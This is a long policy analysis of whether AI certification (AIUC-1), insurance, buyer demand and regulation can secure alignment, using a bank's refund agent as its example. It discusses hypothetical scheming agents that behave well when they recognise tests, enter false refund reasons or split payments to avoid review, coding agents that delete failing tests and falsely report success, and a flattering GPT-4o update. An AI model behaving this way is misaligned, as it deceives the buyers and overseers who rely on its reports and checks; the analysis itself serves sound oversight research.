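The vendor also has a lot of control over what the certificate covers. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and could certify a more limited version than the bank is buying. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

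A large number of tests can give buyers too much confidence. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its own AI products had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests, which covered false answers, prompt injection and several other risks. If 225 of those tests had concerned false answers and the product had passed them all, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.3% by the rule of three.

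In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the US accountants' body that governs SOC 2 reports. The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). This suits the bank, which wants to know both how the vendor safeguards customers' complaints and how the agent responds to them. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive" overstates its scope, since neither SOC 2 nor AIUC-1 requires anyone to examine how the developer trained the model.

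Buyers can also look for certified agents in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) said the listing would help companies find providers that "have demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In it, AIUC wrote more cautiously that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

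### What the 51 requirements check

AIUC attached the full text of the July 2026 standard to that submission. The standard has 51 requirements in force, which fall roughly into three groups by what a checker would look at, though some could fit in more than one.

| What the checker looks at | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, plans and records | 18 | A data policy, a plan for dealing with harmful replies, the developer's results from tests of weapons-related abilities |
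| Safeguards | 26 | Limits on the data an agent can reach, filters for harmful replies, caps on transactions |
| Behaviour under test | 7 | Attempts to make the agent obey planted instructions, invent facts or take unauthorised actions |

Under AIUC-1, outside testers run six of the seven kinds of test at least every three months, and the vendor runs the seventh before release. These tests make AIUC-1 more informative about an agent than ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns management routines. But the published requirements set no maximum rate of false answers, so the bank should ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

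None of the 51 requirements is about hidden aims. The closest is a requirement to test for deception. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* also includes this requirement in its summary of the January version. The July text lists deception as a harmful output, alongside angry responses, offensive content, bias and risky advice. The standard suggests testing with benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups.

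A tester could check for deception by asking the agent about a fee and comparing its answer with the bank's rules. This would catch an agent that readily lies to customers. It would probably miss one that answers test questions honestly but enters false reasons for refunds when it thinks nobody will compare the entries with the complaints. The tests of tool use come closer to catching this second agent, because testers try to get the agent to act outside its authority, but an agent that recognises those attempts as tests could behave well until they are over.

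The standard also requires the vendor to investigate the developer whose model it uses, but the listed topics are data handling, personal data, security and legal compliance. A vendor could meet this requirement without asking whether anyone has tested the model for scheming. AIUC could fairly easily add a request for scheming test results, since it already asks for the developer's own results on cyberattacks and weapons. The scheming results would have the weaknesses of any test for scheming, but the bank would at least know whether such results existed.

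One requirement in AIUC's standard covers outside testing for risks that customers define, so a bank could ask the vendor to add "records a false reason for a refund" to its list of risks without waiting for the standard to change. Each quarter, testers would then give the agent opportunities to do this.

Some of the controls that would help most with such an agent are optional. The standard requires vendors to log what an agent does, but it doesn't require them to record every step, make changes to the log detectable, or have a human approve sensitive actions. Two vendors can therefore hold the same certificate even though only one could show the bank that its agent had not tampered with the log.

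### Limiting an agent without knowing its aims

AIUC argues in its submission that banks should rely on records of what an agent did, not on its stated reasoning. The Financial Stability Board had several times suggested logging the reasoning, but acknowledged in an annex that the reasoning a model displays may not reflect how it reached its answer. AIUC replied that a word-for-word record of the reasoning can therefore give false assurance. It would prefer banks to keep records of the inputs and outputs, the tools the agent used and their settings, the agent's permissions, any human approvals, and the consequences.

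The case for checking an agent's payment records is strong. An agent that splits a $270 refund into three payments of $90 might give a sensible reason for each one, and a reviewer who reads only the reasons could approve them all. A reviewer who checks the records would see three refunds to one customer on one day, and could stop a fourth without knowing why the agent split the refund.

Stated reasoning can still be useful evidence of misbehaviour. If an agent writes that it will split a refund to avoid review, the bank should act on that, even though an innocent explanation would have proved little. Reasoning has also helped testers tell when a model recognises that it is being tested. AIUC would let banks keep summaries of the reasoning as unverified explanations, and its standard includes reasoning among the optional items to log.

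The submission also describes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. AIUC would restrict the agent to approved tools, limit its transactions, record its actions and have an outsider test whether it can exceed its authority. These limits would protect the bank whether the agent was confused or scheming. If the agent can pay out no more than $50,000 a day, the bank cannot lose more than that in a day through refunds.

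A payment limit also has to be high enough to allow legitimate refunds. If those average $40,000 a day, an agent could give away another $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, without reaching the limit. To find the improper refunds, the bank would have to compare a sample of refunds with the original complaints. Advice can't be limited in the same way, because an agent needs no more authority to make a false statement about a loan than to make a true one.

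The bank may reasonably be satisfied with an agent that can do little damage, even if nobody knows its aims. It still needs to know that the limits on the agent work, but an outsider can test that far more easily than the absence of hidden aims. AIUC argues that testing the underlying model alone can't show that an agent is under proper control. Tight control at the bank also doesn't show that the model is safe, since the same model may be dangerous elsewhere with wider powers.

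### What an insurance premium could reveal

Insurance could give the bank a different kind of evidence, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. A simple premium is

premium = *p* · *L* · (1 + *m*)

where *p* is the chance of a loss in a year, *L* is its size and *m* covers the insurer's costs and profit. Suppose a careful vendor's agent has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a $2 million loss, and a careless vendor's has a 2% chance. With *m* at 30%, the careful vendor pays $13,000 a year and the careless one $52,000. If the bank saw both quotes for the same cover, it would learn something about the agents without testing either.

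A premium like this is a good signal in Spence's sense because the worse seller pays more. It can also work like the number on Grossman's apple box, since a vendor with a low premium has a reason to show it to buyers, who can then be suspicious of a vendor that won't.

The insurer first has to tell the two vendors apart. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a loss rate of 0.5% from one of 2%, it would need about 900 customer-years of data on each agent. An agent with 200 business customers would take more than four years to generate that much data, and its developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Car insurers can set prices from past accidents because drivers change little from year to year, but a new model may behave differently from the one it replaced.

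Without such data, an insurer has to base its prices on questionnaires, tests and judgement. A premium based on AIUC-1 tests adds little to the tests, except that the insurer has money at stake if they are wrong. Vendors may also know more about their agents than the insurer does. Akerlof gave medical insurance for older people as an example of adverse selection, where the people most eager to buy at a given price are those who expect to claim. Vendors that have privately seen worrying results may likewise be the most eager to buy cover.

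An insurance premium reflects the risk of claims. For a burst pipe, that is close to the risk of harm, but it may not be for a model that conceals what it does. As with an indemnity, people can't claim for losses they don't know about, so even perfect claims data would omit those losses, and the premium could stay low for years despite a well-hidden fault.

### Losses that are hard to price

Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, began offering optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Depending on the clause, the exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage, or harms such as defamation. The insurer WR Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG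 and Great American had also sought permission from US regulators to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion.

A risk excluded from a general policy can still be insured separately. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when a system performs worse than it did at an initial assessment. If the refund agent was right 95% of the time at the start and falls to 85%, the bank and the insurer can both measure the decline, but they would find it harder to agree on whether the agent had developed a hidden aim.

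Rare losses are hard to price because a record without claims is consistent with a wide range of risks. If an insurer has covered an agent for 1,000 customer-years without a claim, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence range of zero to about 0.3% for the annual chance of a loss. For a $10 million policy, the average yearly cost could be anywhere from nothing to about $30,000.

Losses that happen together are a worse problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 vendors, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, they will total more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so $10 million in premiums and $10 million in reserve will nearly always be enough.

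Suppose all 1,000 agents use the same model, and any serious fault affects all of them at once. The insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. To cover that year, it needs another $990 million in reserve. If investors want 8% a year on that money, each vendor has to pay about $79,000 a year on top of its expected loss of $10,000, compared with an extra $800 if losses were independent.

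Insurers worry about this kind of loss. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI fault that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. AIUC suggests in its submission that banks and authorities track how many institutions depend on the same model or agent platform.

Very large losses distort the price in the other direction. If a vendor with $20 million in assets and a $10 million policy causes a $1 billion disaster, its insurer will pay only $10 million, and the vendor can't cover the rest. The premium therefore reflects only 1% of the harm. Most of the remaining loss could fall on people who never dealt with the vendor and had no say in how much cover it bought.

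### Who pays the auditor

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also helps vendors fix the gaps that it later checks. Sensiba, an audit firm in the scheme, lists six such firms, including itself. The vendor chooses which one to hire, so a firm that is too strict may lose the next contract. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

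AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because their own business would lose money on claims against certified agents. The strength of that incentive depends on how the fee compares with the expected claims. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from a certificate, and approving a careless vendor adds a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. The expected cost is $10,000, so AIUC still profits from approving the vendor. If the added chance is 10%, the expected cost is $100,000 and AIUC does better to refuse. The incentive is weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk, and it disappears for faults that never lead to a claim.

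Accountants have had similar trouble with SOC 2. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, has warned about reports that auditors sign within days or weeks, and about conflicts of interest when auditors accept referrals. The AICPA has since alerted the accountants who review other firms' work to these problems. According to the Journal, a firm's SOC 2 engagements do not meet professional standards if they all have identical reports, sample sizes and tests. The AICPA's involvement therefore gives AIUC-1 professional rules and a way to check accountants' work, but those rules recently failed to stop hurried SOC 2 audits.

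An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's incentives can matter. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated some of the measurements without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

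Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Because the researchers made all the changes at once, the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements helped most.

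AIUC could copy much of this design by assigning auditors at random, collecting the fees in a common fund and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests. The AICPA's peer reviewers examine an auditor's files, which is cheaper than repeating the work but might not expose an invented measurement.

Two differences make the result hard to apply to AI. First, the audits in Gujarat were compulsory, while an AI vendor that dislikes a strict auditor can choose another certificate or do without one. A government could prevent this, for instance by licensing private regulators. Second, the engineers had a reliable instrument for measuring smoke, but auditors have no equally reliable test for hidden aims. If a scheming model passes one team's test because it recognises the test, it will probably pass again when a second team repeats it. Better incentives would make auditors report their findings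 honestly, which helps with false answers and prompt injection but can't make up for a test that misses hidden aims.

### Which sellers want a seal

A weak certificate can attract untrustworthy sellers even if nobody lies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) studied seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, did little to verify whether a site deserved trust. Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with an independent database of sites that sent spam, spread unwanted software or otherwise misbehaved. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites.

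Most certified sites were trustworthy, but visitors who chose a site because it had the seal more than doubled their risk of choosing an untrustworthy one. We would expect this from Spence's condition, because the seal cost an untrustworthy site little more than an honest one, and the untrustworthy site had more to gain. An established shop with satisfied customers hardly needs a seal. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter requirements, and its holders were slightly more trustworthy than average.

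Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is a more encouraging case. To earn this government-backed certificate, an organisation must have five basic protections against common cyberattacks, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. For the higher level, an assessor also tests its computers. The British government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims.

Some of that difference probably arises because careful organisations are more likely to apply. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to know whether the scheme prevents attacks. It matters less to a buyer, because a certificate that careful sellers tend to hold is useful whether or not it made them careful. Cyber Essentials has two advantages that a certificate that an AI agent has no hidden aims would lack. An assessor can see whether a computer is missing an update, and common attacks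 produce enough claims for insurers to notice if certified organisations are no safer than others.

AIUC-1 is too new for a similar comparison. The most useful data AIUC could publish would compare the rate of incidents and claims among certified agents with the rate among similar uncertified agents. If certified agents had lower rates, buyers could treat the certificate as evidence of fewer visible failures, even before anyone knew why.

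The British government has also considered how to make auditors more reliable. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, found that buyers struggle to judge the quality of AI assurance, that skilled people are scarce and that auditors often lack the information they need. The government looked at certifying auditing methods and accrediting audit firms, but chose to start with individual auditors, partly because technical standards for AI are still immature. It planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills auditors need and work out what information companies should share.

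Registered professionals with a code of ethics would have something to lose by signing a careless report, which should help reduce the hurried work seen in SOC 2 audits. But the vendor would still choose and pay them, so the pressure that corrupted Gujarat's auditors would remain. The roadmap also promised £11 million for research into new ways of assessing AI. That research may matter more than the code for detecting hidden aims, because even an honest, skilled assessor needs a test that a scheming model can't easily pass.

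## What buyers have rewarded so far

The two-task model predicts that developers respond to what buyers can see. If so, buyers should by now have rewarded developers for capability and convenience, and only a little for evidence about hidden aims. Buyers' behavior so far fits this prediction, but the evidence is limited, and some of it suggests that buyers get more alignment than the model implies.

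### What large companies say they want

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, about 15% of them in financial services. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44% used Anthropic's. Anthropic had gained the most ground since May 2025. It led in software development and data analysis, which the executives attributed to rapid gains in its models' capabilities. Three quarters of its customers used one of its newest models, while many of OpenAI's customers stayed on older ones, often because those still worked well enough.

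For finished applications, 65% of the executives preferred an established supplier when one was available. Their reasons were trust, integration with existing systems and simple procurement. A buyer can check integration and procurement before signing, but trust is harder to interpret. A bank that has bought software from the same company for 20 years knows that the company fixes faults and answers the phone, but it has learned little about the aims of a model that the company added last year and may not have trained.

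Just over half of the executives also said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up adoption at their companies. One reason they gave was that the models' accuracy and explainability increased trust. Executives can observe accuracy, at least for common questions. They can also read a model's explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

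Wang and colleagues disclose that Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI. They compared their adoption figures with data on about 1,000 other companies and found similar rates. Their sample was not random and included only those already deploying AI, so it may over-represent enthusiasts. Even in a random sample of 100, a result of 65% would be compatible with a true figure from 55% to 74%.

Scheming does not appear in the published results, but this is weak evidence that executives don't care about it. An executive who worried a lot about hidden aims, but saw no difference between developers in that respect, would still choose the most capable model. A better survey would offer executives pairs of agents that differ in price, accuracy and whether an outside assessor had inside access to the developer. If they would pay 10% more for the assessed agent, then the demand exists and credible evidence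 is in short supply.

Procurement questionnaires are more direct evidence, because they show what buyers ask before they pay. The GovAI Coalition uses its factsheet to ask vendors about training data, performance and bias, but vendors could answer vaguely and still pass its review.

### The flattering update

There is a good argument that markets reward alignment. Much of the benefit of an aligned AI agent goes to its buyer, because the agent does what the buyer asks, whereas the benefit that buyers of fair-trade coffee pay for goes mostly to a farmer. A bank loses less money if its agent follows the refund rules, and a developer whose models embarrass their users should lose customers.

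The best-documented case is OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

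Users in OpenAI's trial liked the new version of its model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests also looked good, though none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

The same preference probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

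Suppose an honest reply gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 from users, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* in the total and the main score has the rest, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. Training favours the honest reply until *w* passes one third, then favours the flattering one. A developer could raise *w* past one third with a modest change that looked like an improvement.

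So customers' preferences first made the model more flattering, and a public outcry then led to a correction within days. It came quickly because anyone could recognise the flattery by reading a conversation. But if the bank's agent wrongly assured customers that their refunds were on the way, it might get excellent ratings for weeks, and each customer would discover the problem separately.

The episode also led OpenAI to change its policy on faults other than flattery. It had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, but it now promised to treat such faults as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. The new policy covers faults that are harder to see than flattery, as long as OpenAI detects them.

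Whether OpenAI lost any business over the episode is less clear. Nine months later, it was still the most widely used developer in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, and the executives gave capability as their reason for moving to its rivals. The share of companies comfortable with getting models directly from developers had risen from about 40% in March 2024 to about 80%. Business customers may have regarded the flattery as a problem with a consumer product.

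Coding agents that cheat are a harder test of the argument, because the customers are businesses and often have the skill to catch them. A programmer who finds that an agent has deleted a failing test can try a rival the same day, and 81% of the surveyed companies were already using or testing at least three families of models. But a customer may put up with some cheating. Suppose that over 100 sessions, one agent finishes ten more tasks than its rival, saving an hour on each, but also falsely reports success two more times, and the customer loses three hours each time. The customer gains ten hours and loses six, so the agent that cheats more is still more useful. If the customer notices only one of the two false reports, that agent will seem even more useful than it is.

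### Competition between misaligned models

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, competition between developers would protect buyers even if no single model were aligned. In the paper's example, a doctor consults medical models made by drug companies. Each model's objective includes the patient's health, but also getting the doctor to prescribe its maker's drug.

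The central condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to the user's aims:

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

Here *u*(*a*, *y*) is how good action *a* is for the user when the facts are *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) is how good provider *i* considers that action. The *w*ᵢ are nonnegative weights, *c* is any constant, and *ε* is the largest gap between the mix and the user's aims.

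Suppose each of two drug companies values the patient's health but adds ten points if the doctor prescribes its own drug. Whichever drug the doctor chooses, the average of the two companies' scores is the health benefit plus five. The extra five points are the same either way, so they go into *c*, and *ε* is zero even though neither company shares the doctor's aims.

Collina and colleagues then consider a user who evaluates all the models and picks the best one. Suppose a perfectly aligned model would be worth 80 points to the doctor, but the best model on offer is worth 60. Because the companies' aims average out to the doctor's, switching the doctor to an aligned model would make the companies 20 points better off on average. At least one company would therefore gain by offering an aligned model, which the doctor would pick, so 60 can't be a stable outcome. If the companies' aims only approximately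 average out to the doctor's, the proof guarantees the doctor at least 80 − 2*ε*.

If some patients need no drug at all, the average of the companies' scores is the health benefit plus five when the doctor prescribes either drug, and the health benefit alone when the doctor prescribes nothing. The best constant is then 2.5, which leaves a gap of 2.5 and lowers the guarantee to 75. Adding more drug companies wouldn't remove the bias towards prescribing something, because they would all have it. AI developers may share biases too. If they all train on customers' ratings, they all have some incentive to flatter, and competition won't cancel it out.

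The experiments mainly test whether a good mix exists. In one, the researchers used a language model's ratings of 1,000 ethical scenarios to represent a person's values. They then reworded the model's instructions to make 100 imperfect versions of it. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. In a test on films, the target was the average rating from real viewers. The reduction there was about 75%, although an unweighted average of the versions did worse than the best single version. The best mix of nine models also came closer to people's answers in US opinion polls than any single model did.

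Collina and colleagues also simulated markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the proof guarantees, and adding a second provider usually helped considerably. They call these experiments simple and stylised. The providers in the model earn no revenue and care only about what the user does.

For hidden aims, the most important assumption is that the user knows how each model will behave before choosing one, but the bank knows only how each agent behaved in its trial. The trial may be a poor guide to how a model like Fable 5.2 will behave afterwards, since it took a forbidden shortcut far less often when told it was in a benchmark. If one agent is worth 80 to the bank during the trial and 50 afterwards, and another is worth 70 throughout, the bank will buy the first, so competition would reward models for behaving well in trials.

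### Whether visible and hidden alignment improve together

People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have argued for years about whether a developer has to solve alignment to win the commercial race. Optimists say nobody will buy a powerful agent that can't be trusted. Perhaps fewer than 500 people could check a technical proof that a model is aligned, but everyone else can defer to them, as airline passengers defer to the engineers who certify aircraft. Optimists also expect governments and the press to make it very hard to release a dangerous model.

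Sceptics reply that customers pay for a model that appears to do what they want. A developer can satisfy them by finding bad replies and training the model not to give them. This may work well for today's models but fail for more capable ones that face situations the training didn't cover, or that understand what the training rewards. The sceptics add that research with a commercial payoff will get funded anyway, so research on hidden aims most needs non-commercial funding.

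The disagreement is partly about what happens when a developer trains away the faults that customers notice. Suppose a model has 60 faults that customers notice and 40 that they don't. Training that makes the model more honest in general might remove 90% of both kinds, leaving six visible faults and four hidden ones. Training that teaches the model to conceal its faults could instead hide 54 of the visible ones, leaving six visible and 94 hidden. Customers would see the same drop from 60 to six in both cases and would reward either developer equally.

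Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of alignment improve together. Researchers who trained models to be more sycophantic found that the models also became more sensitive to signs that they were being tested. If the reverse is also true, a developer that reduces flattery because customers dislike it may also get a model whose test results are more informative. But the experiment only made models worse, so it doesn't establish that the reverse is true.

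Other evidence suggests the opposite. The training that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to make covert actions rarer also made the models recognise tests more often. Neither result settles the question, because nobody has a reliable measure of hidden aims to compare with the visible faults.

Whether reducing visible faults also reduces hidden ones probably depends on the fault. Cleaner training data could reduce both kinds of mistake in a careless agent. This is much less likely for an agent that conceals things on purpose, because pressure to remove visible faults also pushes it to conceal better.

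Even real improvement in an agent's visible behaviour can increase the damage from hidden faults, because customers who see fewer mistakes become less careful. A bank that finds few mistakes in its agent's work may raise the refund limit from $100 to $5,000 and stop reading the logs. The agent may be just as likely as before to have a hidden aim, but the bank can now lose 50 times as much on each refund.

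### What the US government asks for

A government can ask for more than a bank can, because it spends more and many suppliers want its business. In April 2025, the White House (2025) issued new policies on using and buying AI. In July, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains what agencies should do about it. OMB is the White House budget office. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

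- a policy on acceptable use
- a model card or similar document
- guidance for users
- a way to report bad answers

An agency that wants more information may ask how training affected the model's factual accuracy, what standing instructions the vendor gave the model, and how it scored for bias and honesty.

The memo doesn't require anyone to check whether a model has hidden aims. The vendor also writes most of the evidence. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. Other policies govern those systems, where a hidden aim could do some of its worst damage.

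The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, went further in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have let the government run its own automated tests on the working system at any time, without telling the vendor what was in them. As with the bank's own pilot, the vendor couldn't have tuned its product to the tests. The draft would also have required vendors to give notice within seven days of finding that a change had weakened a system's safeguards, and to make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days to evaluate a major new model before the old one became unavailable.

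The same draft shows that a powerful buyer may demand less safety as well as more. It would have barred an AI system from refusing the government's requests on the basis of the vendor's policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft appeared after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". A developer's restrictions may protect people outside the contract, and a buyer has no commercial reason to pay for that protection.

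Industry objected, and GSA published a milder draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract and stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had complaints, including about the requirement for "unbiased AI principles".

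The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The government kept its right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and it may suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. If the government ends a contract because of a breach, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order.

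The clause covers chatbots and agents, and it overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's own contract, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Few banks could get all of these terms. The government could also look for scheming under its right to test for "other factors", but it would be testing from the outside, and a scheming model might recognise the tests.

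The government hasn't used its purchasing power to demand inside access for an assessor. OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. It also points out that agencies often buy through resellers, whose disclosures depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. A reseller therefore can't give an assessor inside access without the developer's consent.

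An agency could still require inside access without receiving any secrets itself. It could buy only models whose developers had let an independent assessor examine the training records and the models' internals, and ask for the assessor's conclusions. A developer might refuse and give up the sale, especially if federal contracts were a small part of its revenue. Refusing would be harder if several large buyers made the same demand, but each buyer has a reason to wait for the others.

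The companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models. A company that split this equally among three developers would pay each about $2.3 million, so it would be unlikely to pay, say, $2 million for an audit of one developer. A hundred such customers could share the cost at $20,000 each, but if the assessor published its conclusions, companies that paid nothing could read them too.

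## Where regulation has to replace buyer demand

Buyer demand can fail to secure an alignment property either because the buyer can't see the property or because the harm falls on somebody else. In the first case, the bank would pay more for an agent without hidden aims, but it can't tell which agent that is. In the second, even a fully informed buyer pays too little. If the bank had a perfect test for hidden aims, it would pay up to the amount it expected to save by avoiding agents that cheat it, but it would pay nothing extra for making strangers safer.

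### What prevention is worth, and to whom

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, for instance by disrupting payments and power supplies in many countries. Removing that risk is worth 0.001 × $5 trillion, or $5 billion, to society as a whole. The developer and its customers have much less to lose:

| Who is paying | Most they can lose | Value to them of removing the risk |
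|---|---|---|
| Society | $5 trillion | $5 billion |
| The developer | $500 billion, everything it owns | $0.5 billion |
| All its buyers together | $50 billion | $50 million |

A safeguard that costs $1 billion would be worth five times that to society, but neither the developer nor its buyers would pay for it. The developer would pay $200 million for a safeguard to avoid ruin, though its buyers would not. These figures are invented, and people disagree enormously about the 0.1% risk, but the ratios don't depend on it. If buyers bear 1% of the harm, they value prevention at 1% of its worth to society, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

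Even $50 million overstates what buyers would pay to prevent such a disaster. The bank can't protect itself by choosing a careful developer, because another developer's model could cause the same disaster. If 100,000 business customers share the $50 million equally, prevention is worth $500 to each, and each would rather the others paid.

External harm can also be small and routine. Suppose the bank's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 customers a refund of $30 each. The bank keeps $30,000 that it owes them, at least until somebody complains. It could find these errors by checking a sample of conversations, but it has a financial reason not to look hard.

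### Which law suits which property

The five claims about the bank's agent fall into different places once we ask who can check them and who gets hurt. False answers and hidden aims each appear twice, because the same fault can hurt the bank or someone else:

| | Harm falls mainly on the buyer | Harm falls mainly on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer can check** | Uptime; false answers that cost the bank money. *No special law* | Bias; false answers that cost customers money. *Liability* |
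| **Buyer can't check** | The data promise; hidden aims that cheat the bank. *Required disclosure, with compelled access and audit* | Hidden aims that endanger strangers. *Compelled access and audit, approval before release, and liability as a backstop* |

The bank can measure uptime and loses money when it falls, so ordinary contract law is enough and the government doesn't need to inspect it.

It is less clear whether buyer demand is enough to secure the data promise, because the letters belong to the bank's customers. But a bank that leaked them would face its own regulators and a lot of angry people. Because it would bear much of the harm, it would pay for the proof. The law can help by requiring developers to disclose how they use customers' data and by giving an auditor the right to see the records.

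The bank can test its AI agent for bias with matched refund requests, but customers bear the harm. Experience with New York City's hiring law suggests that publishing the results may change little by itself. If customers can sue, some of the harm becomes an expense for the bank, which then has a reason to run the test and demand a better agent from the vendor.

Liability is much weaker against a disaster, because nobody can pay $5 trillion in damages. Requiring approval before release makes sense only for harm like that, where a remedy afterwards comes too late, and would be heavy-handed for an agent that gets card fees wrong.

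The same model may have both kinds of hidden aim. An aim that costs the bank a few refunds could do far more damage where the model can alter safety research or write code for power stations. The bank would pay only to avoid the refunds, so the law has to consider the most dangerous setting where the model will be used.

### What current laws make developers show

Three US states have passed laws regulating the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and impose their heaviest duties only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

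These laws cover hidden aims only when the aims pose a catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, that means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's threshold is 100 people. The laws list a model evading the control of its developer or user as one route to catastrophe, which would include a scheming model with enough power. An agent that quietly gives away $3.65 million of a bank's money each year falls far below the damage threshold.

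A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it recognises and responds to dangerous capabilities. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

California law requires AI developers to report scheming as a safety incident. The duty applies when a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But a developer can report only the scheming it detects, so successful scheming goes unreported.

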